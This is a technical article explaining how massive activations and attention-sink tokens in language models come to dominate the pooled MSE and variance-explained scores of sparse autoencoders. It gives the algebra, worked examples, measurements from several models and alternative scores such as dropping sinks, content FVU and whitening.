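# How high-norm tokens and massive activations distort sparse autoencoder reconstruction scores

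## Sparse autoencoders, averaged error and unusually large activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to interpret the model. It takes in an activation vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and rebuilds it as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, corresponds to something the model uses in its computation. An obvious first test is how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original, and researchers usually report the result as one number averaged over many thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the text. In many models, a very small group of tokens has activations far larger than the rest, and the average depends mostly on them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan,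 2026), an unreviewed preprint of November 2026, provides many of the direct measurements of this effect.

### From the residual stream to a reconstruction

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, keeps one vector for each token position and revises it layer by layer. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position alone. Neither block replaces the vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for block $i$ as

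$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\text{RMSNorm}(H_i)),$$

where $H_i$ holds the vectors of all positions, one per row, and RMSNorm rescales each row to a standard length before the block reads it. The running total is the residual stream. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, describes it as a shared memory in which a block's output lingers until a later layer overwrites it. An enormous number that an early block adds will therefore persist through the network unless some later block subtracts it.

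An SAE works on the residual-stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ at one position of one chosen layer. In the TopK design, which Delisle and Tan take from Gao and colleagues (2025), the encoder and decoder are

$$\mathbf{u} = W(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu} - \mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{c}, \qquad \mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}_k(\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{u})), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\mu}.$$

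The encoder first subtracts the average activation $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and a learned offset $\mathbf{b}$. The matrix $W$ turns what remains into one score per feature, and a second learned offset $\mathbf{c}$ shifts the scores, which gives $\mathbf{u}$. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. With $k = 2$, for example, the scores 3.1, 0.4, −2.0 and 1.7 become 3.1, 0, 0 and 1.7. The decoder multiplies each nonzero score by its feature's direction, a column of $D$ with length one, sums the results and adds $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ back. For GPT-2, where $\mathbf{x}$ has 768 entries, Delisle and Tan use 3,072 features and $k = 64$, so about 2 percent of the features are active on each token.

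Delisle and Tan train each dictionary on five million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations each. TopK limits how many features may fire but does not penalize large coefficients, so a very long vector need not use more features than a short one. The training data exclude only padding, so they keep the special tokens that a tokenizer adds by default, such as the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that many tokenizers place before the text. Since every text entry is cut to at most 128 tokens, at least one position in 128 is the first of its sequence.

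### Two scores that pool before they divide

The standard training loss is the mean squared error (MSE). Over $N$ tokens, with $\mathbf{x}_t$ the activation at token $t$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t$ its reconstruction,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \|\mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|^2.$$

The double bars stand for the length, or norm, of a vector: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An MSE of 500 means little by itself, because activations in one model may be ten times as long as in another. For comparisons researchers turn to the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the total squared error by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

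$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}.$$

An FVU of zero means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that returned the mean activation for every token would score one. Many papers report the complement, variance explained, so an FVU of 0.004 appears as 99.6 percent.

MSE and FVU both pool squared quantities over all tokens, and FVU then divides the total squared error by the total squared distance from the mean. A token far from the mean therefore adds a large term to FVU's denominator, and the SAE's full squared error on that token is added to the numerator. Computing the ratio separately for each token and averaging the results would give long and short vectors equal weight. MSE also weights them unequally, and because it is the training loss, the imbalance is present during training as well as evaluation.

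### Four things that are easy to confuse

The literature on unusual activations uses several terms that sound alike. They describe different objects.

A *massive activation* is a single, unusually large value in a hidden state, in one dimension at one token position. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and counts a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 or more times the median magnitude in the same hidden state. The paper describes this definition as loose, but massive activations are so much larger than other values that the exact threshold rarely matters. In short inputs to LLaMA2-7B, a hidden state has about 40,000 values, and at most four of them are massive, always in the same two dimensions.

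An *outlier dimension* has unusually large values at most token positions. Dettmers and colleagues (2022) called such dimensions outlier features, and Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, call them channel-wise outliers. Sun and colleagues (2024) apply a test that is more lenient than this definition. A dimension qualifies if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 in more than a quarter of layers and at 6 percent of tokens, on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which held massive activations. Outlier dimensions and massive activations also seem to have different origins. Raman and colleagues trace channel-wise outliers to the rescaling step inside normalization, whereas massive activations start in feed-forward blocks.

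When a score subtracts each dimension's mean, it removes most of any large value that is nearly the same at every token. But if a dimension has a huge value at one token in a hundred and is near zero elsewhere, its mean is only about a hundredth of that value, so about 99 percent of the value remains at that token after the subtraction.

A *high-norm token* is a position whose activation vector is longer than a cutoff chosen by the analyst; every other position is an ordinary token. Massive activations tend to produce high-norm tokens because a vector's squared length is the sum of its squared entries. Four thousand entries of size 0.2 add 160 to that sum, while a single entry of 2,000 adds four million. Delisle and Tan set a separate cutoff for each model, for instance a norm of about 752 in GPT-2.

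An *attention sink* is a position that receives a large share of attention from later positions, regardless of which token is there. The term describes attention weights, not the size of activations. People conflate sinks with massive activations because the two usually occur on the same tokens, often the first one.

### Why models develop sinks and massive activations

Xiao and colleagues (2023) described attention sinks, and the usual explanation for them starts from the softmax function. An attention head compares the current position with itself and every earlier position, obtains a score $s_j$ for each, and converts the scores into weights

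$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}.$$

Attention weights are all positive and sum to one, so a head can't give every token zero weight. Suppose a head copies information from a certain kind of earlier word, and the text so far contains no such word. Spreading its weight over unrelated tokens would mix irrelevant content into the current position. The head can avoid this by putting its weight on a fixed position that contributes little to the output. The first token works well because every later position can attend to it, and Sun and colleagues (2024) add that it is the only token involved in every prediction within a sequence.

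Sun and colleagues (2026) trace how the large values arise, most closely in LLaMA2-7B. One or two early feed-forward blocks create them. These blocks multiply two projections of the same input, so the values in a handful of output dimensions grow with the square of the input's alignment with one particular direction. Most tokens barely align with that direction, but the first token reliably does. Because it has no earlier position to attend to, its attention block reduces to one fixed linear map, the same for every prompt, which pushes the vector toward that direction. When Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item in the first position in turn, more than 98 percent produced massive activations in each of seven models. Periods and newlines can produce them in a similar way, since early heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself.

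Raman and colleagues find the same origin, but by checking individual operations inside the blocks. In LLaMA and Qwen models, the large values first appear in the product of the two projections. GPT-2 has no such product, and the values first appear directly after the feed-forward block's nonlinearity. The residual stream then carries them forward. According to Sun and colleagues (2026), the following blocks add amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller in the affected dimensions, until one or a few late blocks cancel the large values by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. The large values are therefore nearly unchanged in the middle of the network, where Delisle and Tan train most of their dictionaries.

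### How tightly the two phenomena are linked

Sun and colleagues (2024) found that attention concentrates on exactly the tokens that carry massive activations, including delimiters as well as the first token, and argued that massive activations cause this concentration. They proposed that models learn a constant bias term for attention and store it in these activations. To support this, they trained models with explicit bias terms in the attention mechanism, and those models did not develop massive activations.

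Later work keeps much of the mechanism but weakens the causal claim. According to Sun and colleagues (2026), normalization links massive activations to attention sinks. When two or three entries dominate a vector's length, dividing by that length shrinks the other entries to almost nothing, so different tokens with massive activations become nearly the same sparse vector. Their keys, the vectors against which an attention head compares the current position, are then nearly constant too, and a head can learn to favor them in any text. Sinks can also form in other ways. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time, and recorded perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better), the sink ratio (a percentage summarizing how common sinks are) and the largest activation.

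| Training set-up | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normalization before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded element-wise function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

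In the second and third rows, sinks persist without very large activations. The gate removes both, which fits the idea that a sink is a makeshift way to turn a head off, but this result doesn't show whether either can occur without the other. The last row gives evidence that large activations can persist without sinks, because sinks become much rarer while the largest activation grows tenfold. Vemula cites earlier work with a similar result, in which a modified softmax whose weights need not sum to one removed the sinks but left the massive activations in place.

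Researchers still disagree about whether models need massive activations. The table suggests that they do not, since perplexity hardly changes when the large values are absent. Vemula tested this by splitting the residual stream into a scratch channel and a protected channel from which the model reads its answer, reasoning that a clean answer channel should make the large values unnecessary. The protected channel still developed an outlier on the first token. This is some evidence that the large values serve a function, but the models had only 160 and 290 million parameters. The protected channel's outlier was also much smaller relative to the median than the one in the standard 290-million-parameter model, and that standard model showed almost no preference for the first token, unlike the larger models in which others have studied the phenomenon.

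The dispute has limited bearing on how an SAE is scored, because an SAE has to rebuild the activations of a model that already exists. If that model has massive activations, they enter the sums in MSE and FVU whether or not a different design could have avoided them. Under the norm cutoffs that Delisle and Tan chose, high-norm tokens make up only 1.4 percent of tokens in GPT-2, 1.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9 percent in Pythia-1.4B. When about one token in a hundred carries most of the squared length, an average over all tokens may reveal little about the ordinary ones.

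## The algebra: how a few tokens control a pooled score

How much those few tokens matter follows from the definition of FVU, before anyone measures a model. Sort the tokens of an evaluation set into groups in any way, for instance into high-norm and ordinary tokens. For each group $g$, let $E_g$ be the SAE's total squared error on the group's tokens and $S_g$ their total squared distance from the mean $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ of all tokens. With $S$ as the sum of the $S_g$,

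$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_g E_g}{S} = \sum_g \frac{S_g}{S}\cdot\frac{E_g}{S_g} = \sum_g s_g\,\text{FVU}_g, \qquad s_g = \frac{S_g}{S}.$$

Pooled FVU is therefore a weighted average of the group FVUs, where each group's weight $s_g$ is its share of the total squared distance from the common mean. If 1 percent of tokens account for 90 percent of that distance, the FVU on the other 99 percent has a weight of only 0.1.

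The identity holds for any fixed reference point, not only the mean. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, a study of how activations at different positions correlate, subtract no mean at all and compute

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t\|^2}.$$

Here a group's weight is its share of the total squared norm. Cagnetta and Acevedo warn that fewer than one token in a thousand would dominate this score for the SAEs they use if no tokens were excluded. Reconstructing the mean activation also raises the uncentered score, so an SAE that always returned the mean would usually score above zero.

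### From a few tokens to one direction

In this section, a *sink* is a high-norm token at an attention sink. Suppose sinks make up a fraction $p$ of all tokens and all have the same vector. The ordinary tokens have mean $\mathbf{m}$ and total variance $\sigma^2$, which is their average squared distance from $\mathbf{m}$. The sink vector is $\mathbf{m} + \Delta\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is a unit vector and $\Delta$ is the sink's distance from the ordinary mean.

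The assumption of one constant vector is exact when a tokenizer always places the same BOS token first, because the first position attends only to itself. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, the norm at the first position did not vary across eight prompts. In the middle layers, it was about 14 times the typical norm at later positions. In models that run without a BOS token, the first token differs from text to text, so the assumption is an approximation. It rests on the fixed linear map that Sun and colleagues (2026) found at the first position, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that massive activations keep a stable direction once they have formed, which also supports it.

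The mean of all tokens lies slightly away from the ordinary mean, at $\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{m} + p\Delta\mathbf{u}$. A sink is $(1-p)\Delta$ away from this point, and the center of the ordinary tokens is $p\Delta$ away. Averaging the squared distances over all tokens gives the total variance

$$V = p(1-p)^2\Delta^2 + (1-p)(\sigma^2 + p^2\Delta^2) = (1-p)\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\Delta^2.$$

The term $(1-p)\sigma^2$ comes from the spread of the ordinary tokens. The term $p(1-p)\Delta^2$ would vanish without sinks, and all of it lies along the single line $\mathbf{u}$, as the covariance matrix shows:

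$$C = (1-p)\,C_{\text{ordinary}} + p(1-p)\Delta^2\,\mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^\top.$$

The first principal component (PC1) is the direction of greatest variance, so the variance along it is at least as large as the variance along $\mathbf{u}$, which is at least $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. Dividing by $V$ gives a lower bound on the PC1 share $w_1$:

$$w_1 \;\ge\; \frac{p\Delta^2}{\sigma^2 + p\Delta^2} = \frac{r}{r + L}, \qquad r = \frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2}, \quad L = \frac{1}{p}.$$

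With one sink per sequence, $L$ is the sequence length. A few distant tokens therefore produce one dominant direction in the statistics, even if ordinary tokens hardly vary along it. A large PC1 share can also come from an outlier dimension that varies widely across most tokens, so a researcher has to remove the sinks and refit PC1 to find out which is responsible.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result without centering. If the BOS token's norm is much larger than the others, the matrix of activations must have one dominant singular value. A simple version follows from the fact that a matrix's largest squared singular value is at least the squared norm of any of its rows. If one row is 30 times as long as each of 127 others, a single direction holds at least 900/(900 + 127), or 87.6 percent, of the total squared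 magnitude.

### A worked example

With one sink per 128 tokens and $\Delta^2 = 900\sigma^2$, the sink is about thirty times as far from the ordinary mean as an ordinary token is. Cagnetta and Acevedo put the norms of such tokens at ten to a hundred times those of other tokens, so thirty is a moderate choice. The sinks then account for 900/(900 + 128), or about 87.5 percent, of the variance. Of the total variance, 86.9 percent comes from the sinks' own positions, and another 0.7 percent falls on the ordinary tokens because the sinks pull the common mean away from the ordinary mean. The remaining 12.5 percent comes from the ordinary tokens' spread around their own mean.

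Now suppose that the SAE leaves 20 percent of the ordinary tokens' own variance unexplained. The pooled score is

$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.125 \times 0.20 + 0.869 \times \text{FVU}_{\text{sink}}.$$

If the SAE reconstructs the sinks with an FVU of 0.001, the pooled FVU is about 0.026, and a paper would report 97.4 percent of variance explained. If its FVU on the sinks is 0.5, the pooled FVU is about 0.46. In both cases, the ordinary tokens, which are 127 of every 128, have the same reconstruction, with an FVU of 0.20. In the first case, doubling the ordinary tokens' FVU to 0.40 would raise the pooled FVU only from 0.026 to 0.051. Raising the sinks' FVU from 0.001 to 0.030 would have the same effect.

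Longer sequences dilute the sinks, provided that each sequence still has only one.

| Tokens per sink | Sinks' share of variance | Pooled FVU if sink FVU is 0.001 | Pooled FVU if sink FVU is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.5% | 0.026 | 0.46 |
| 512 | 64% | 0.073 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 | 31% | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The share reaches one half when $L$ equals $r$, here at 900 tokens. Two groups could evaluate the same SAE on the same kind of text and publish FVUs that differ by a factor of five only because one cut the text into shorter pieces. The shares in the table are close to the PC1 shares of 87.6, 66.6 and 33.0 percent that Delisle and Tan measured in Pythia-160M at 128, 512 and 2,049 tokens. Some of that agreement is luck, because the first token cannot be the only source of the PC1 share, which was still 80.0 percent at 128 tokens without the first positions.

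### Splitting the score by direction

Because the sinks add variance along one line, it also makes sense to split FVU by direction. Let $\mathbf{v}_1$ be the unit vector along PC1. The error $\mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t$ has a part along $\mathbf{v}_1$ and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The same is true of $\mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}}$. Summing over tokens and dividing as before gives the identity that Delisle and Tan use:

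$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

$\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ compares only the parts along PC1, and content FVU compares only the perpendicular parts. The identity holds for any unit vector, so it still holds when the sample estimate of PC1 is slightly off. PC1 is the useful choice because no other direction accounts for more of the variance.

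If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total squared error lies along PC1, the identity rearranges to

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} = \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{1 - w_1} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1} \quad \text{when } \varepsilon \approx 0.$$

If an SAE reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, its total FVU therefore understates its content error by a factor of $1/(1 - w_1)$. In the worked example, this factor is about 8 if PC1 contains little besides the sinks' variance, and multiplying the total FVU of 0.025 by 8 gives the ordinary tokens' FVU of 0.20.

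The factor rises steeply as the PC1 share approaches one. It is 10 at 90 percent, 100 at 99 percent and 1,000 at 99.9 percent, so even rounding the share can change it noticeably. Delisle and Tan's PC1 share for Qwen-2.5-7B is 99.888 percent, which gives a factor of 893, and they measured a ratio of 891.5. Rounding the share to 99.9 percent would raise the factor to 1,000. Across the nine models they checked, the approximation was accurate to within 0.2 percent.

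### Which comparisons survive

The factor $1/(1 - w_1)$ depends only on the activations and not on the SAE. If several dictionaries for the same layer all rebuild PC1 well and are scored on the same tokens, each total FVU is the content FVU multiplied by the same constant. Both scores therefore rank the dictionaries in the same order, and a dictionary with 10 percent less content error than another also has 10 percent less total error. Delisle and Tan scored four SAEs from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. The four SAEs, all for layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, had very different dictionary sizes and between 35 and 127 active features per token, but the content-to-total ratio was 1.555 for every one.

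Total FVU ranks dictionaries in the same order as content FVU only while errors along PC1 are negligible. The identity implies that a difference of $\delta$ in $\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ outweighs any opposite difference in content FVU smaller than $\delta\,w_1/(1-w_1)$. At a PC1 share of 99 percent, the multiplier is 99, so a dictionary with a PC1 FVU of 0.001 would rank ahead of one with 0.003 even if its content FVU were 0.19 higher. Removing the sinks can also reverse a ranking, as Delisle and Tan found with Qwen Scope, a set of released SAEs for Qwen models. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, the SAE with 50 active features had a total FVU of 1.02 and the SAE with 100 had 1.10. After they dropped the tokens with extreme norms, the scores were 0.24 and 0.21, which put the SAE with 100 active features ahead.

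Even when the SAE rebuilds PC1 perfectly, the pooled score is misleading as an absolute measure of reconstruction. In the worked example, the SAE explains 97.4 percent of the total variance but misses a fifth of the ordinary tokens' variance. Comparisons across layers are also unreliable, because the PC1 share changes from layer to layer and the factor changes with it. In Delisle and Tan's results for Gemma-2-9B, a *Gemma Scope* dictionary at layer 9 has a total FVU of 0.228 and one of similar size and sparsity at layer 21 has 0.181, which makes layer 21 look easier to reconstruct. Their content FVUs are in the opposite order, at 0.236 for layer 9 and 0.282 for layer 21.

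*FineScope* (2025), a method for choosing training data with SAEs, uses FVU as the training loss to make errors comparable across layers and activation scales. Dividing by the variance removes differences in units but not differences in the PC1 share, so equal FVUs at two layers can still correspond to very different content errors.

### Alternative scores

The most direct remedy is to drop some tokens and compute FVU on the set $K$ of those that remain:

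$$\text{FVU}_K = \frac{\sum_{t \in K} \|\mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|^2}{\sum_{t \in K} \|\mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_K\|^2}.$$

Three rules for choosing $K$ are common:

- by position: $K = \{t : t \text{ is not the first position of its sequence}\}$
- by identity: $K = \{t : \text{token } t \text{ is not a special token}\}$
- by norm: $K = \{t : \|\mathbf{x}_t\| \le c \cdot \text{median norm}\}$

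Dropping the first position is simple but keeps any sinks at periods and newlines. Dropping special tokens, as Lieberum and colleagues do in evaluation, removes BOS but misses the ordinary word that usually becomes a sink when a model runs without BOS. A norm cutoff finds sinks wherever they occur, but it requires a choice of $c$ and may select different tokens at different layers. Cagnetta and Acevedo discard BOS and then every token whose squared norm exceeds 20 times the layer's median squared norm, or about 4.5 times the median in norm. In their models, a wide gap separated the tokens above the threshold from those below it, so the exact threshold made no difference. Under all of these rules, the dropped tokens don't count toward the score, so an SAE that badly distorts the dropped sinks scores as well as one that preserves them.

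The mean $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_K$ must be computed from the kept tokens alone. The mean of all tokens is $p\Delta$ away from the center of the ordinary ones, so using it would add $p^2\Delta^2$ per token to the denominator, and the sinks would still improve the score after being dropped. In the worked example, this adds only $0.055\sigma^2$ and lowers an FVU of 0.20 to 0.19. If sinks made up 3 percent of tokens at the same distance, it would add $0.81\sigma^2$ and lower the FVU to 0.11. PC1 also needs to be refitted, because the old PC1 mostly reflects where the dropped tokens were. The average $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ inside the SAE does not change, because it is part of the dictionary.

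Another option keeps every token but divides its error by its own squared norm:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\|\mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|^2}{\|\mathbf{x}_t\|^2}.$$

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) uses the same ratio without the squares. A sink that occurs once in 128 tokens then has a weight of only 1/128. The argument for this weighting is that later blocks read the residual stream only after normalization has removed the vector's length. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues give this reason for training on activations taken directly after normalization, and note that each input vector then has the same importance whatever its norm. The score ignores the absolute size of errors, so it barely reflects poor reconstruction at the sinks. Like other uncentered scores, it can also be low when an SAE reconstructs little more than a large component shared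 by all activations. Subtracting the ordinary tokens' mean first would avoid this.

Whitening equalizes directions instead of tokens. With the principal directions as the columns of $V_{\text{pc}}$ and $\lambda_i$ the variance along direction $i$, it replaces each activation by

$$\mathbf{y}_t = \text{diag}\big((\lambda_i + \eta)^{-1/2}\big)\,V_{\text{pc}}^\top(\mathbf{x}_t - \boldsymbol{\mu}),$$

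where $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by almost zero. Its effect on the score becomes clear if one extends the PC1 split to all $d$ principal directions. On the data that supplied the $\lambda_i$, and with $\eta = 0$,

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}\,\text{FVU}_i, \qquad \text{FVU}_{\text{white}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \text{FVU}_i.$$

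PC1 now has a weight of $1/d$. In the worked example, a sink's squared length along PC1 shrinks to about $(1-p)/p = 127$, however large $\Delta$ is, while the average squared length of all tokens is $d$, or 768 in GPT-2. All tokens stay in the score, but strong and faint directions now count equally, so noise in a direction that barely varies counts as much as a prominent feature. Delisle and Tan limit this by setting $\eta$ to $10^{-4}$ of the largest $\lambda_i$. Sinks inflate the largest $\lambda_i$, which raises $\eta$ and leaves faint directions less fully whitened. Delisle and Tan whiten the training data and undo the whitening before they measure error.

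Projecting out PC1 and reporting content FVU is less drastic, since it discards one direction and leaves the rest in their natural proportions. It also discards whatever ordinary tokens encode along PC1. A single projection is enough only if the sinks lie along a single line. If BOS tokens and newlines had clearly different sink vectors, their variance would spread over two directions. The score also still includes the part of the SAE's error on sink tokens that is perpendicular to PC1. Delisle and Tan's error figures for Qwen-2.5-7B imply that high-norm tokens, which are 1.9 percent of all tokens, still account for about a quarter of the squared error outside PC1.

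The remaining possibility is to report $\text{FVU}_g$ for each group of tokens. If the report includes the shares $s_g$, nothing is lost, because a reader can recombine them into the pooled score. This works only if all groups use the common mean. The squared distance of a group with $n_g$ tokens and mean $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_g$ splits into

$$S_g = \sum_{t \in g}\|\mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_g\|^2 + n_g\|\bar{\mathbf{x}}_g - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2,$$

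and a group FVU based on the group's own mean has only the first of these terms in its denominator. For sinks, that term is tiny compared with the other. Suppose that they vary among themselves as much as ordinary tokens do. A sink FVU of 0.001 against the common mean then becomes 0.89 against the sinks' own mean, and 0.5 becomes 443.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which proposes SAEs based on cosine similarity, sorts tokens into quartiles by norm and divides each quartile's error by the variance within that quartile. In the top quartile, a standard SAE's variance explained was large and negative, although its pooled score matched that of the cosine-based SAEs. Both scores are correct, but they have different denominators, and a footnote explains that the variance within the top quartile is small relative to the global variance used in the pooled score.

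A group can also be a single position. Lieberum and colleagues plotted reconstruction loss by position for SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with special tokens masked. The loss started close to zero and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. For residual-stream SAEs, it then rose more slowly before leveling off. A pooled error therefore depends somewhat on sequence length, even without BOS.

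The table shows each score for the worked example, with an ordinary FVU of 0.20 throughout. It assumes that ordinary variance spreads evenly over 768 dimensions. The last column also assumes that the sinks' error spreads evenly over every direction except PC1.

| Score | Sink FVU 0.001, error along PC1 | Sink FVU 0.5, error along PC1 | Sink FVU 0.5, error outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled FVU | 0.026 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
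| Sinks dropped, mean recomputed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Error divided by each token's squared norm, after centering on the ordinary mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Whitened FVU | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.7 |
| Content FVU | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.7 |
| Separate FVUs, ordinary and sink | 0.20 and 0.001 | 0.20 and 0.5 | 0.20 and 0.5 |

Only the separate FVUs show both that reconstruction is unchanged for ordinary tokens and that it is much worse for sinks. Poorly reconstructed sinks affect content FVU and whitened FVU in one case but not the other, depending on the direction of the error.

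### The same weights in training

In training, the imbalance acts through the gradient of the MSE. For a feature with direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ and coefficient $z_{tj}$ on token $t$, this gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{MSE}}{\partial \mathbf{d}_j} = -\frac{2}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} z_{tj}\,(\mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t).$$

Suppose one token is $s$ times as far from the mean as another and the SAE makes the same relative error on both. The coefficient and the error are both $s$ times as large, so the token contributes $s^2$ times as much to the gradient. The gradient for the encoder matrix $W$ also grows as $s^2$, because it multiplies the error by the input, while the gradient for the encoder's offset $\mathbf{c}$ grows only in proportion to $s$. With $s = 30$, a sink counts 900 times as much as an ordinary token, and one sink among 128 tokens supplies about 88 percent of the summed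 gradient magnitudes, which is essentially its weight in pooled FVU.

As the SAE learns to reconstruct the sinks, their influence on the gradient shrinks but does not disappear. An FVU of 0.001 corresponds to an error of about 3 percent of the sink's length, and an FVU of 0.20 to about 45 percent of an ordinary token's length. Under the same assumptions, a sink still contributes about 64 times as much to the gradient as an ordinary token. Sinks also have nearly identical vectors and therefore similar errors, so their contributions add up, while those of ordinary tokens partly cancel.

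Rescaling the whole loss doesn't change the balance between sinks and ordinary tokens within a batch. Gao and colleagues divide the MSE by a constant computed once at the start of training, and *FineScope* divides it by the variance of each batch, but both methods divide every token's error in a batch by the same number. When batches are small, dividing by batch variance also weights some batches more than others. In the worked example, a batch with no sink has only about an eighth of the usual variance, so its tokens receive about eight times the usual weight. The effect is slight in batches of 4,096 activations, which contain about 32 sinks on average. Changing the balance within a batch requires rescaling tokens individually, dropping some of them or removing the direction that the sinks share.

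## Where the variance lies in measured models

The gap between a pooled score and the ordinary tokens' score depends on how far the high-norm tokens are from the rest and how often they occur, both of which can be measured. Several groups have measured the size and position of massive activations without using an SAE. The PC1 shares below come from the unreviewed preprint by Delisle and Tan, but the other groups' surveys provide some checks on them.

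### Sizes, dimensions and positions

Sun and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic survey, covering 25 models from the LLaMA, Mistral, GPT-2 and other families. In a short input to LLaMA2-7B, the four largest magnitudes at a middle layer were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The tenth largest was 46, the hundredth was 11, and the median was about 0.2. Even if every other value were as large as its rank allows, the four massive activations would hold 96 percent of the squared magnitude. But an input of this kind has only about ten tokens, so the first token contributes a larger share of the total than it would in a long text.

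In each of the seven models in the table, the massive activations occupy the same two dimensions whatever the input.

| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Dimensions | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 1415 and 2533 | Sun and colleagues (2024) |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 2100 and 4743 | Sun and colleagues (2024) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 2070 and 3398 | Sun and colleagues (2024) |
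| Llama-3.2-3B | 328 and 303 | 588 and 1016 | Raman and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 301 and 275 | 788 and 1384 | Raman and colleagues |
| GPT-2 XL | 450 and 389 | 506 and 1591 | Raman and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9,057 and 5,757 | 458 and 2570 | Raman and colleagues |

Raman and colleagues call the sixth model GPT-2, but it must be GPT-2 XL, because the smaller versions have no dimension 1591. They also measured LLaMA2-13B, averaging over 100 text samples, and found magnitudes of 1,211 and 708 in the same two dimensions. The two groups agree closely on the one model that both list. Magnitudes differ far more between models. The largest value in Qwen2.5-7B is 30 times the largest in Llama-3.1-8B, although the two models are similar in size.

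Within a model, massive activations hardly change from text to text. Over 100 sequences, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the largest activation averaged 2,557 in LLaMA2-7B, with a standard deviation of 141, and 1,278 in LLaMA2-13B, with a standard deviation of 15. In LLaMA2-7B, the variance is therefore about 0.3 percent of the squared mean. This supports treating all sinks as one constant vector, as the algebra above does.

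The position of massive activations varies more between models. Sun and colleagues (2024) sorted the models into three groups:

- In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token has massive activations.
- In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the first token has them, and so does the first period or newline in the text.
- In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also occur at other delimiters and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" and "of".

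In the second group, a text with neither a period nor a newline has two massive activations instead of four. For Mixtral, the additional tokens are mostly near the start, even in sequences of 4,096 tokens. These results are for text without a BOS token. Adding one left the positions unchanged in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B but moved some of Mixtral's massive activations onto BOS. Instruction tuning changed little, except that Mixtral's newline tokens no longer had massive activations.

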